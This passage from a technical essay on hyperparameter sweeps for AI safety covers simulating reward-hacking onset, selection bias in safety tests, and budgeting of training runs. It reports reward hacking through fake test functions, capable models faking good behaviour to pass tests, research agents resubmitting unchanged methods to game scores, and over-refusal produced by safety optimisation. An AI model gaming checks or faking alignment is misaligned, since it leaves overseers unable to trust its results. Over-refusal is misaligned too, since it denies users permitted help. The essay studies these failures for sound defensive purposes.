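where $S_t$ holds the probabilities at step $t$, $B_t$ holds the simulated answers, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The term $\alpha$ strengthens or weakens existing habits, and $\beta$ (unrelated to the KL coefficient) adds new ones, such as a hack that spreads from one prompt to others. Deng and colleagues learn both terms from a few real runs. Repeating the simulation 100 times gives a range of likely onsets, since chance decides which answers the model happens to sample.

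This also explains why sampling more answers per prompt made hacking start earlier. If 2% of the answers to a prompt are hacks, the chance of sampling at least one hack is 28% with 16 samples and 73% with 64. A lab that follows the usual advice to sample more answers when it has more compute may therefore cause hacking to start earlier.

### How accurate the simulator was

In the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, all using the same recipe. They then predicted the onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight recipes that varied in learning rate, number of answers and prompt order. They compared the prediction for each recipe with ten real runs that used different seeds.

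SimHack's predicted median onset was wrong by 11.3% on average. Using five real runs of the same recipe to predict the median of the other five gave an error of 23.5%. The simulator also ranked the recipes better, with a rank correlation of 0.85 compared with 0.67.

The simulator beat real runs partly because the onset depends strongly on the seed. The 23.5% is the average difference between two groups of five runs with identical recipes, and for one prompt order it was 45%. Five runs give a noisy estimate of the typical onset, so a good simulator can be more accurate. A lab that trains one model per recipe could easily rank two recipes wrongly.

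Both methods had zero error on one of the eight recipes, which used a lower learning rate. Its runs probably never started hacking, so all of them counted as ending on the last step. Without that recipe, the errors are 12.9% and 26.9%, and SimHack was more accurate on six of the remaining seven. SimHack was hardly better than five real runs at predicting the step before which 20% of runs start hacking, a measure of the early onsets that a cautious lab would worry about most.

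Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose four prompt orders that it predicted would delay hacking. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four standard ones.

The ten small runs use about 133 GPU-hours, and one 4-billion-parameter run uses about 49. Once the lab has fitted the simulator and sampled from the large model, testing another recipe takes almost no additional compute. Actually training the large model five times with each of the eight recipes would take almost 2,000 GPU-hours.

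These results cover two known loopholes with a working detector, and the main test used only the first loophole. If the detector misses a hack, the simulator learns the wrong label. The simulator also cannot produce an exploit that is absent from both the small runs and the initial samples. Its equations cover the learning rate, the number of answers and the order of the prompts, but not the KL coefficient. A lab with a 5% limit on hacking would need to predict when hacking reaches 5%, which is much earlier than the step at which half of the answers are hacks.

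### Failures that cheap runs cannot show

A small model can't show failures that require abilities it lacks. The 0.6-billion-parameter model could write a fake test function, so its runs were informative about that loophole. But if an exploit requires finding a subtle bug in the training software, small models may never discover it, and a map based on their runs will then mark settings as safe even though the large model cheats at them. Testing more configurations on small models doesn't correct this error.

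Short runs have a similar blind spot for late failures. In the experiments by Miao and colleagues, for example, reward hacking appeared late in training. Suppose the lab in the invented example spends the compute of 64 full runs on 12 rounds of the 81-configuration scheme above. It starts 972 configurations but trains only 12 to the end. If the survivors are as likely to lie in a pocket as random configurations, the chances of finding each pocket are:

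| Pocket | 64 full random runs | 12 rounds, failure visible by step 10 | 12 rounds, failure visible only after step 270 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93% | over 99.9% | 39% |
| B | 40% | over 99.9% | 9% |

Early stopping is therefore excellent for failures that appear at once and poor for those that appear late.

The proxy method above also stops a trial early if, for five steps in a row, drift from the reference model rises by more than 15% per step, the reward falls by more than 10% per step, or the reward stays at zero. Reward hacking usually raises the reward, so the reward rules won't catch it. The drift rule might, but stopping the trial would leave the lab without a model it can test. A lab mapping the landscape could keep a random sample of the rejected configurations running to the end.

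### What paired maps would show

How much compute to use on small models depends on how often they share the large model's failures. Suppose a small run takes a fifteenth of the compute of a full one, and the lab replaces 32 of its 64 full runs with 480 small ones. Those 32 full runs would have had a 73% chance of hitting pocket A and a 23% chance of hitting pocket B. The 480 small runs will almost certainly find either pocket if the small model has it in the same place. Ignoring the few full runs needed to confirm a find, the swap improves the chance of finding pocket A only if the small model is more than 73% likely to share it. For pocket B, the threshold is only 23%, so small models are most useful for finding failures that full runs would probably miss.

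A lab could estimate these chances by training two model sizes on the same configurations. With 64 configurations, two seeds and the two models from SimHack, this would take about 8,000 GPU-hours, less than Deng and colleagues used for their dataset. The second seed would show how closely two maps of the same model agree, and maps of different sizes should not be expected to agree more closely than that.

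The lab should add configurations on both sides of known failure boundaries and report what share of the large model's failures the small model also shows. A rank correlation over all 64 pairs wouldn't be enough. If failures fill about 5% of the space, only about three configurations would fail, and the correlation would mostly reflect differences between safe ones.

If the safe region has the same edges in small and large models, the lab can map most of the landscape with small models and check it with a few full runs. If the edges shift by a steady factor, such as a threefold lower learning rate for the large model, testing a third size would show whether the lab can extrapolate the shift. If the large model fails at settings where the small one is safe, small runs can still suggest where to look, but only full-size runs can show that the remaining space is safe.

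## Whether repeated selection makes safety tests misleading

After a sweep, a lab usually keeps the configuration with the best test results out of dozens, which can make those results misleading in two ways. The chosen model's score may be partly luck, a problem statisticians call selection bias. The model may also have a fault that the tests can't detect, because the lab selects for passing the tests, which isn't always the same as being safe. Testing on more prompts reduces the first problem but not the second.

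### How luck flatters the best of 60

In the 108-run safety grid, Li and colleagues measured over-refusal for 60 configurations on 250 harmless prompts. Suppose that in a sweep of this size every configuration has a true over-refusal rate of 10%. A measured rate then has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{250}} \approx 0.019$$

or 1.9 points. The measured rates are roughly normally distributed around 10%, and the lab picks the lowest. The lowest of $k$ independent standard normal draws lies on average $c_k$ below zero, where

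$$c_k = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,k\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{k-1}\,dz$$

and $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the normal density and distribution function. For $k = 60$ this is 2.32, so the best configuration appears $2.32 \times 1.9 \approx 4.4$ points better than it is. The exact binomial calculation gives 4.1 points. The lab would report about 6% over-refusal, and its users would get 10%.

The bias grows slowly with the number of configurations, since $c_k$ is 1.54 for 10 configurations and 3.24 for 1,000. Halving the bias takes four times as many prompts.

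Selection can still be worthwhile when the configurations' true rates differ. If those rates vary around 10% with a standard deviation of 2 points, the selected configuration has, on average, a measured rate of 3.6% and a true rate of 6.6%. It is better than a typical configuration, but only about half of the apparent improvement is real.

The calculation also assumes that the models make independent mistakes, although they all answer the same prompts. A mistake that two models share doesn't affect which of them looks better, so the bias depends on how often they differ. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania et al., 2019) compared 66 image classifiers. On average, exactly one model in a pair was right on 15% of images, compared with the 38% expected if their mistakes were independent. The bias is proportional to the square root of this share, so it would fall from 4.1 points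 to about 2.6 if the language models were as similar to each other as those classifiers.

### Selection bias in real training

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) measured this bias in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They took 75 fine-tuning runs, each with 10 to 31 saved checkpoints, and split the test questions into halves. The checkpoint that did best on one half beat the final checkpoint by 1.33 percentage points on that half but by only 0.05 points on the other, so almost all of the apparent gain was luck. Configurations probably differ more than checkpoints of the same run, so choosing among configurations should preserve more of the gain.

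Selection can also leave a lab worse off than if it hadn't searched. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) reanalysed searches from seven earlier collections, mostly of conventional machine-learning models. In about 10% of cases, the winning configuration did worse on new data than the default or the first configuration tried. In about 60%, the final choice did at least as well on new data as every configuration that had led the search before it. Both figures exclude searches that hardly improved on their starting point.

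### Passing the test without being safe

Testing a model on new prompts of the same kind can show whether it passed by luck, but not whether it behaves well only on that kind of prompt. Alignment researchers disagree about how much selection adds to this second danger. Some think choosing models by a safety test is about as harmful as training on it, because the lab optimises for a pass either way. Others argue the two differ fundamentally, and support this with a simple calculation.

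Suppose a lab has a list of training ideas, 10% of which produce an aligned model. Aligned models pass its safety test 90% of the time, and misaligned models pass 10% of the time. If the lab tries 100 ideas, 10 models are aligned and 9 of them pass. The other 90 are misaligned, and 9 of those pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned, up from 10% before the test.

Now suppose the lab adds a term to its training loss that penalizes failing the test. If every misaligned model that fails is a small step in weight space from a misaligned model that passes, training will probably produce the model that passes. Nearly every model then passes, and the chance of alignment stays at about 10%.

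Testing only at the end avoids this. The lab can discard each model that fails and draw another idea at random until one passes, which takes between five and six attempts on average. The first model to pass still has a 50% chance of being aligned, because the lab has never pushed a model towards passing.

The result depends heavily on what share of ideas work and how well the test separates aligned models from misaligned ones. If only 1% of ideas work and aligned models are just twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the chance that a model is aligned from 1% to about 2%. The argument gives a reason to keep a good test out of training, but keeping a weak test out doesn't make it more informative.

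The opposing reply starts from the same rule of probability. If $A$ means that the model is aligned, then

$$\text{odds}(A \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid A)}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{not } A)} \times \text{odds}(A)$$

Training on the test usually lowers the ratio, but it may also raise the share of aligned models. The lab should care about the product of the ratio and the odds of alignment before the test, which gives the odds that a model that passes is aligned. Without training on the test, the odds after a pass in the example are $9 \times \tfrac{1}{9} = 1$, or a 50% chance of alignment. Suppose training on the test cuts the ratio from 9 to 2 but raises the share of aligned models to 40%. The odds after a pass are then $2 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{4}{3}$, and the chance rises to 57%. If the share rises only to 20%, the chance falls to 33%.

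Training on a safety test is most likely to help early on, when the model is too weak to fake good behaviour and the training may shape what it values. A more capable model may instead learn to fake good behaviour to pass the test. Neither training on a test nor avoiding it is therefore always right, but a lab that does train on one needs a different test to measure the result.

### Where a sweep falls between validation and training

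With grids, factorial designs and random sampling, the lab fixes the configurations before any test and uses the scores only once, to choose the winner, so these methods resemble the validation case. An adaptive search, in which each score influences the next configuration, is closer to training on the test. It still applies much weaker pressure than training does, because it adjusts a handful of numbers after dozens of results, while training adjusts billions of weights at every step.

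Whether the extra pressure does harm depends on how the test's mistakes are distributed. Suppose that alignment is a property of the configuration. In the example, misaligned models pass 10% of the time, which could come about in two ways:

- The mistakes are scattered, so every bad configuration passes with one seed in ten. A search that favours areas with many passes then finds the good configurations, which pass with nine seeds in ten.
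- The mistakes are concentrated in a blind spot, a tenth of the bad configurations where every model passes. The blind spot then has a higher pass rate than the good configurations, and a search that maximises passes ends up in it.

If a lab samples configurations at random until one passes, that configuration has a 50% chance of being aligned in both cases. A thorough adaptive search would do much better in the first case and much worse in the second. Choosing the top score from a random sweep also favours the blind spot, so part of the danger comes from selecting the highest score. A lab can reduce this danger by setting a safety limit in advance and choosing among the passing configurations on other grounds, such as capability.

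Selection bias is easier to limit. According to Mania and colleagues, an adaptive searcher can, in the worst case, make the scores of $k$ models misleading by an amount of order $\sqrt{k/n}$ on a test with $n$ questions, compared with $\sqrt{(\log k)/n}$ for models chosen independently of the test. Their example of a bad strategy resembles selectively combining the models, which a search over a few hyperparameters can't do.

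Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, use a bound that makes this precise. If a search can only return one of $M$ models that don't depend on the test questions, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every one of those models has a measured rate within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true rate, however the search chooses among them. For a list of 1,024 configurations with fixed seeds and $\delta = 0.05$, this is 3.3 points with 5,000 prompts but 14.6 points with 250. The bound is cautious, but it shows that an adaptive search needs a large test set more than it needs a short list of candidates. It doesn't rule out a blind spot, because a model can have the same hidden fault on every new prompt of the same kind.

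Bertran and colleagues also let AI research agents tune models on eight tasks, one of which was reward modelling. The agents saw only a validation score after each attempt, and some made several hundred attempts. Their gains carried over to unseen data. When the team gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the score at all costs, 38 of 102 checkpoints scored more than 10% better on validation than on new data. Repeated scoring was therefore far less harmful than access to the examples. However, the eight validation sets each had at least 5,000 examples, or millions of tokens of text, while many safety tests have only a few hundred prompts.

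### Configurations that share data and a base model

The 50% figure also depends on the training ideas succeeding or failing independently. But configurations in a sweep usually share a base model, a dataset and a reward function, so they tend to share faults.

Suppose it is equally likely that 19% of the configurations give an aligned model or that only 1% do. The average is still 10%, and if the first model passes, it still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But if ten models fail before one passes, those failures are evidence that the true rate is 1%, so the eleventh model has only a 25% chance of being aligned, even though the test hasn't changed.

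A shared fault that the test can't detect is worse, because every configuration passes. Sixty passes then repeat a single observation about the dataset or the base model, so they are weaker evidence than they seem. The students that inherited sycophancy from their teachers through neutral data could all have passed in a sweep with no sycophancy test. Similarity between models reduces selection bias but also makes each additional pass less informative.

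### Automated researchers and a hidden benchmark

AI agents can now repeat the cycle of training, testing and choosing hundreds of times. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) at Anthropic studied how this affects safety tests. For each of ten alignment failures, such as sycophancy, deception and jailbreaks, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, trying to improve an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. In each cycle, an agent read the earlier results, wrote a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and received scores on three to five safety benchmarks.

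The agents knew the names of these benchmarks but never saw the test examples. For each benchmark, the evaluator measured how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. The evaluator also rejected methods that clearly reduced capability. One more benchmark for each failure stayed hidden from the agents, in an account that only the evaluator could read.

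According to the study's earlier version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the agents tried between 44 and 221 methods per failure. The best method for each failure closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark.

The team then used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so it was no longer independent of the selection. For the final test they used Petri, which they had not used to select these methods. In Petri, another model invents scenarios and talks to the tested model to provoke bad behaviour. Models trained with the chosen methods were safer than the untrained models for almost every failure and conversation length.

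This is good evidence that a long adaptive search can produce real safety gains, but the result depended on scoring several different benchmarks at once. When agents optimised for a single prompt-injection benchmark, the winner closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark and 2.0% on a second, and widened the gap on a third by 11.9%. Three teams that each optimised for one jailbreak benchmark together proposed 1,188 methods, and the winning methods showed almost no average improvement on benchmarks they hadn't been optimised for.

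Choosing the winning method over one from the middle of the ranking may also have done little to improve safety. On Petri's scale from 1 to 10, where lower is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5 for deception, the mid-ranked method 5.4, and the winner 5.7. For prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Chen and colleagues tested only four methods for each of these two failures and treat the result as an open question. Selection bias would produce this pattern, but so would a limit on how safe such small models can become.

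In a separate run on a 32-billion-parameter model, optimisation led to over-refusal. The team rejected any submission that refused harmless requests measurably more than the original model did. The best submission that passed this check scored 21.6. Every submission that scored higher failed it, including the top one at 48.0. Without the check, the search would have chosen a model that was safer partly because it was less helpful.

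The agents also tried to exploit luck. Monitoring flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating, and 26 of these were unchanged methods that an agent had resubmitted in the hope of a better score. One of these re-runs ranked among the top three methods for the failure it targeted. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that even without cheating, the winning method's score is "biased upwards", because it is the highest of about 150 scores.

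The study has other limits. Its blog version reports that the benchmarks had about 200 test examples on average. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winners, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. All ten still passed the capability check, which reliably catches only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Some of the hidden benchmarks were closely related to the visible ones. The hidden test for power seeking, for example, used other games from the same collection. Researchers already knew how to measure all the failures tested, so the study can't show whether the same search would create or hide an unknown one.

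### Keeping tests back

A lab can protect its conclusions by keeping some tests out of the sweep. New prompts from the same test are enough to correct for selection bias, but to find a blind spot in the test itself, the lab needs another test with a different format, source and judge.

In the earlier example, a model that passes one test has a 50% chance of being aligned. If it also passes a second test that is right 90% of the time and makes independent mistakes, the odds that it is aligned rise from 1:1 to 9:1, which is a 90% chance. If the second test makes the same mistakes as the first, the chance stays at 50%.

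A test also becomes less informative if the lab picks another model from the sweep after every failure. Suppose an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing the final test by luck. If the lab submits ten such models in turn, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$, so a pass should count for less after each failed attempt.

The lab can also limit the information a search gets from its everyday tests. Bertran and colleagues replaced the numerical score with a single bit showing whether the agent's model had beaten the previous best. On all eight tasks, these agents did about as well as, or better than, agents that saw the full score. In a safety sweep, this would make it harder to select settings based on small differences that are probably due to chance, but it wouldn't stop the search from moving toward settings whose problems the tests miss.

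### Confirming the winner and counting the attempts

The simplest way to correct for selection bias is to train and test the chosen configuration again. After settling on a configuration, the lab trains it with a new seed and tests the new model on prompts not used in the sweep, so the new score excludes the luck in training and testing that may have helped the configuration win. If the lab plans to release the model from the sweep itself, it needs only new prompts, because that model keeps any advantage its seed gave it.

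The confirmation test should be larger than the sweep's tests. At a true rate of 10%, the 95% margin of error is 3.7 points with 250 prompts and 1.2 points with 2,500. If the lab tests three equally good finalists on 2,500 prompts each and again picks the one with the lowest rate, selection bias returns, but it lowers the measured rate by only about half a point on average.

A lab should also record how many configurations it tried, including abandoned ones and repeats. Readers can then estimate the bias from $c_k$ and see how many failures came before the pass. Recording the plan before the results arrive makes the count harder to adjust afterwards. In the Anthropic study, every agent had to describe its method in writing before training, and the system froze this text so that the agent couldn't rewrite its reasons to suit the score.

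## How many runs to buy: compute cost against the risk of a missed failure

A lab should keep adding runs to a search as long as the reduction in risk from the next run is worth more than the run costs. To apply this rule, the lab needs the price of a run and two quantities that are harder to find: the chance that another run reveals a failure, and the harm that an undetected failure would do.

### What recent sweeps cost

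The compute for a single post-training run can range from about one GPU-hour to more than 9,000. Li and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on their final safety dataset in 0.99 GPU-hours. In *How Much, Then Where* (2026), which trains agents with reinforcement learning, 24 runs for testing hyperparameters took 1,152 of the project's 9,520 GPU-hours, an average of 48 each. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that the OLMo 3 team tried four learning rates for supervised fine-tuning in parallel, each using 256 GPUs for 36 hours, or 9,216 GPU-hours.

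The table shows the cost of 64 runs of each kind at \$2 per GPU-hour, the rate *Olmo 3* uses for its own costs. The projects used different GPUs, so the comparison is rough.

| Kind of run | GPU-hours per run | 64 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Safety fine-tuning, 8B model (Li and colleagues) | 1 | \$130 |
| Reinforcement learning for agents (*How Much, Then Where*) | 48 | \$6,100 |
| Short reinforcement-learning test, 8B model (Khatri and colleagues) | 3,500–4,000 | \$450,000–510,000 |
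| Supervised fine-tuning, OLMo 3 32B | 9,216 | \$1.2 million |
| Long reinforcement-learning test, 8B model (Khatri and colleagues) | 16,000 | \$2.0 million |

Labs already use far more compute on experiments than on final runs. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, calculate that searches, ablations and failed runs used 82.2% of the 8.34 million GPU-hours behind OLMo 3. The share was 97.1% for DPO, enough to repeat the final runs 33 times, and 91% to 93% for reinforcement learning, enough for 10 to 13 repeats. They also cite an estimate, based on financial disclosures, that final training runs account for only 10% to 23% of research and development compute at three major AI companies. A few dozen runs is therefore a realistic budget, though much of this compute went to questions other than safety.

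### The expected cost of a search

Suppose a lab does $n$ runs at a price of $c$ each. Let $q$ be the probability that a failure region exists and $m(n)$ the chance that the search misses it. Let $e$ be the chance that the chosen configuration, or a later change to it, then lands in the missed region, and $H$ the harm if that happens. The expected cost is

$$C(n) = c\,n + q\,m(n)\,e\,H$$

For random draws and a region that fills a share $p$ of the space, $m(n) = (1-p)^n$. One more run lowers this by $p(1-p)^n$, so the run is worth buying as long as

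$$q\,e\,H\,p\,(1-p)^n > c$$

The prices and probabilities in this example are invented. A run costs \$20,000, close to the \$18,432 for one of the OLMo 3 fine-tuning runs. Each pocket from the 64-run example has a 50% chance of existing. The lab will change its recipe five times without repeating the search, and each change is as likely to land in a pocket as a random configuration is. That makes $e$ about 20% for pocket A and 4% for pocket B.

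| Harm from an undetected failure | Runs worth buying to find A | Runs worth buying to find B |
|---|---|---|
| \$10 million | 17 | 0 |
| \$100 million | 74 | 0 |
| \$1 billion | 130 | 259 |

At \$100 million, the first run aimed at pocket B reduces expected harm by only \$16,000, because one run is unlikely to find the pocket and later changes are unlikely to land in it. But the same random runs search for both pockets, so the lab should add the two benefits, which leads it to stop at 86 runs.

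The harm is the hardest figure to estimate, but a tenfold increase in it adds only about 56 runs to the search for pocket A. The expected cost also changes little near the best number of runs. If only pocket A is possible and the harm is \$100 million, 74 runs give an expected cost of \$1.97 million and 64 runs give \$2.01 million.

In practice, nobody knows how large the region is. The chance that 64 random runs miss it and one later change then lands in it is $p(1-p)^{64}$. This is greatest when $p$ is about 1.5%, where it reaches 0.57%. The search usually finds larger regions, and later changes seldom land in smaller ones. For $n$ runs the maximum is about $0.37/n$, so with $k$ later changes a cautious lab can minimise

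$$c\,n + \frac{0.37\,q\,k\,H}{n}, \qquad \text{which gives} \quad n = \sqrt{\frac{0.37\,q\,k\,H}{c}}$$

With the invented prices and a harm of \$100 million, this rule gives 68 runs. Quadrupling the harm doubles the number of runs.

### Why a missed region matters when the chosen configuration is safe

In this example, the chosen configuration has passed its test and lies outside both pockets, so all the expected harm comes from later changes to it. Such changes are common and can move a recipe further than its developers intend.

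*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a paper on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, describes one case. The developers increased the number of harmful prompts used to build refusal examples from 50 to 465 and left the amount of general data unchanged. This unintentionally cut the share of general data from about 49% to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled. The size of that increase is uncertain because the early tests used only 34 over-refusal prompts. A later scan varied only the share of general data and used 184 over-refusal prompts. Over-refusal fell as the share rose to 50% and increased again at 60%.

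Moving a recipe to another model has a similar effect. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that OLMo 2 needed significantly higher learning rates than a published Llama 3.1 recipe used. Khatri and colleagues found that computing the final layer at higher numerical precision made little difference to their finished recipe on an 8-billion-parameter model, but helped on a larger mixture-of-experts model. A team that had dropped this setting as unnecessary would have lost that benefit on the larger model. A new model's behaviour before training is also a poor guide to how it will respond to an old recipe. In coding experiments by Deng and colleagues, a model that cheated more often at the start could take longer to reach the point where cheating dominated.

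Small changes to the KL coefficient can have large effects too. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, ideal training multiplies an answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, apart from rescaling, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ is the KL coefficient. If the reward model overrates a bad answer by 0.1, the error multiplies that answer's weight by 7.4 at $\beta = 0.05$ and by 55 at $\beta = 0.025$, an increase that a team halving the coefficient to speed up learning might not expect.

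Combining changes adds further risk, as OpenAI suspects happened with GPT-4o. Hugging Face advises testing every change, however small, including library upgrades. A lab that can't afford a full safety test for each change can prepare during the original search by including some configurations with changes it expects to make later.

### What a clean sweep proves

If all 64 random runs pass, the lab can say with 95% confidence that less than 4.6% of the space fails, as in the earlier sycophancy example. If the true share were 4.6% or more, at most one such search in twenty would have no failures. When all $n$ runs pass, the bound is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, or roughly $3/n$, an approximation known as the rule of three. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 runs, all passing. If one of the 64 runs fails, the bound rises to 7.2%.

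*Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) recounts Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 point that seeing no events doesn't justify concluding that the risk is zero. A sweep with no failures should reassure the lab less about a small failure region than about a large one. If each pocket initially had a 50% chance of existing, 64 runs without a failure would lower that to 7% for pocket A but only to 37% for the smaller pocket B.

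The bound requires independent random draws, so it doesn't apply to a grid, even if every grid run passes. Suppose every configuration with a learning rate above 0.6 on the scaled axis fails, and the grid holds the learning rate at 0.5. Then all 64 grid runs pass even though 40% of the space fails.

The bound doesn't apply to an adaptive search either, because the runs depend on one another. Kaur (2026) likewise argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that an expert who attacks a model with a hundred prompts, adjusting each to the last reply, has done one independent trial. If a Bayesian search starts with 16 random runs and chooses 48 more adaptively, only the first 16 count towards the bound, so it is 17%. The bound is only a guide for a scrambled Sobol sequence.

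A lab can also invalidate the bound by changing the search space after seeing the results. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) notes that developers may already have tuned a system to pass the test. The equivalent in a hyperparameter search is to narrow a range after a failure and count only the runs that still fall within it. To certify the narrower space, the lab needs new random draws from it.

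### The designs side by side

The table collects the miss rates for the invented example, averaged over the possible positions of the pockets.

| Design | Misses A | Misses B | What it finds best | Parallel runs? | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time, 21 runs | 56% | 84% | How far each setting can move from the usual recipe | Yes, from a fixed baseline | Failures show up when one setting changes |
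| Grid over three hyperparameters, centred levels | 67% | 83% | Interactions among the three | Yes | The lab picked the right three |
| Inscribed central composite, 32 runs | 69% | 86% | Trends and pairwise interactions | Yes | The surface is smooth |
| Random draws | 7% | 60% | Failures of any shape, and the share that fails | Yes | The ranges cover what the lab will use |
| Latin hypercube | 4% | 58% | The same, with more even coverage of each axis | Yes | The same |
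| Bayesian optimisation, 16 random and 48 adaptive runs | At least 39% | At least 77% | A good configuration, and failures right beside it | In batches | Similar configurations give similar results |
| Random draws, then tracing pocket A's edges | 7% | Up to 71% | The edge of a known failure region | Partly | Some run has hit the region, and results are repeatable |

Random draws and Latin hypercubes find the pockets most often, partly because the pockets' abrupt edges give the other designs no slope to follow. But most labs are first looking for a configuration to train with, and in the table Bayesian optimisation or a good existing recipe is the better choice for that.

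### A staged plan for 64 runs

No single row of the table covers everything a lab needs, so it makes sense to divide the budget. Khatri and colleagues did this in a study of more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They tested design choices in short runs, trained the stable ones for longer and combined the best into one recipe. They then undid one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours to check that each still helped alongside the others. Three independent runs of the finished recipe gave an error margin of 0.02 for its highest achievable pass rate, and the largest single run used 100,000 GPU-hours. They aimed to improve performance, but a safety search can follow a similar order.

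| Stage | Compute, in full runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Screening with 120 small-model runs | 8 | 12% |
| Spread sampling at full size | 32 | 50% |
| Refinement near the candidate and the edge | 14 | 22% |
| Confirmation with new seeds | 10 | 16% |

Screening gets the smallest share of the budget because a small run here takes a fifteenth of the compute of a full one, and because results from small runs may not hold for full ones. The lab draws the 120 configurations at random and notes which hyperparameters matter and where the small model fails. It shouldn't rule out any part of the hyperparameter space on this evidence alone.

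Spread sampling gets half the budget because no other stage can find unsuspected failures in the full-size model. The lab trains a model at each of 32 configurations, chosen at random or from a scrambled Sobol set, and saves every model for later tests. If all 32 runs pass and the configurations were chosen at random, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of configurations that fail is 8.9%.

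For refinement, the lab picks a candidate and places about eight of the 14 runs around it, changing several settings together, as later updates are likely to. The other six test settings where small or full-size models have failed. Four of these can locate one edge of a failing region by bisection, and two can check whether a failure repeats. If no run has failed, all 14 go around the candidate.

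The ten confirmation runs all use the final configuration, with new seeds and test prompts kept out of the search. If all ten pass, the lab can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 26% of seeds fail. With only five runs, all passing, the bound would be 45%. The tighter bound matters most if the lab will use the recipe to train again. A lab that will release only one model can test that model directly and move some of these runs to spread sampling.

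The plan gives up half of the full-size random runs. The table shows how far the small runs make up for them, counting only the first two stages and assuming that the lab follows up every failure in a small model:

| Chance that the small model has the same pocket | Misses A | Misses B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27% | 77% |
| 50% | 14% | 53% |
| 70% | 8% | 44% |
| *64 full random runs, for comparison* | *7%* | *60%* |

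At 70%, the plan is nearly as good as 64 random runs at finding pocket A and better at finding pocket B. It also leaves 24 full runs for refinement and confirmation. If the lab is worried about a failure that small models are too weak to show, it should spend the screening budget on full-size sampling instead.

### The case for spending on better tests

A run reveals a failure only if the lab's tests detect it. If the tests catch a bad model with probability $d$, the chance that 64 random runs all fail to reveal a pocket is $(1 - p\,d)^{64}$. For pocket A, this is 7% with a perfect test and 27% with one that catches half of the bad models. The lab would need 129 runs to get back to 7% with the weaker test. At the invented price, the 65 extra runs cost \$1.3 million, and the lab could do a great deal of work on its tests with that money.

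Money spent on tests is also more useful than money spent on new runs, because a better test can evaluate every saved model and every later change, while a new run adds one point to one map. The missing over-refusal results in the safety grid by Li and colleagues suggest that testing can be the bottleneck even when training is cheap. Hugging Face recommends checking the evaluation suite before training any models, because the suite's results guide every later decision.

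Adding prompts is often a poor way to improve a test. Kaur asks how far a clean result should shift a lab's beliefs about two possibilities, such as a model that gives harmful answers 0.1% of the time and one that gives them 0.05% of the time. If both are equally likely at first, a clean result on 520 prompts lowers the probability of the worse model only from 50% to 44%. This holds only if the prompts are independent. If they come in groups of ten similar ones, with a correlation of 0.1 within groups, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones.

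The number of prompts a lab needs depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the two harm rates being compared again start out equally likely. Kaur calculates that a lab then needs 915 prompts with no harmful responses to rule out a harm rate of 1% in favour of half that rate, 9,204 for a rate of 0.1%, and 92,097 for 0.01%.

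A test that better distinguishes unsafe models from acceptable ones can provide the same evidence in far fewer trials. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a skilled attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the attack fails once, the probability that the model is unsafe falls from 50% to 10%. The same shift would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts at the 0.1% rate. An attack that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones is much less useful. These rates are invented, and a lab would have to measure them for its own tests.

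Improving the tests helps most when the current ones are weak. For small pockets, raising $d$ by a tenth is worth about as much as adding a tenth more runs, which would cost \$128,000 on a budget of 64 runs. Once the tests catch nearly every bad model, improving them further gains little, and even a perfect test can't detect a failure in a configuration that nobody has trained. With 21 random runs, a perfect test misses pocket A 42% of the time.

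A lab therefore needs to know $d$ before it decides how to divide its money. Kaur recommends measuring a test on a reference model known to have the problem. A hyperparameter search can supply such models, because any run that lands in a failure region produces a bad model on which the lab can try its next test.
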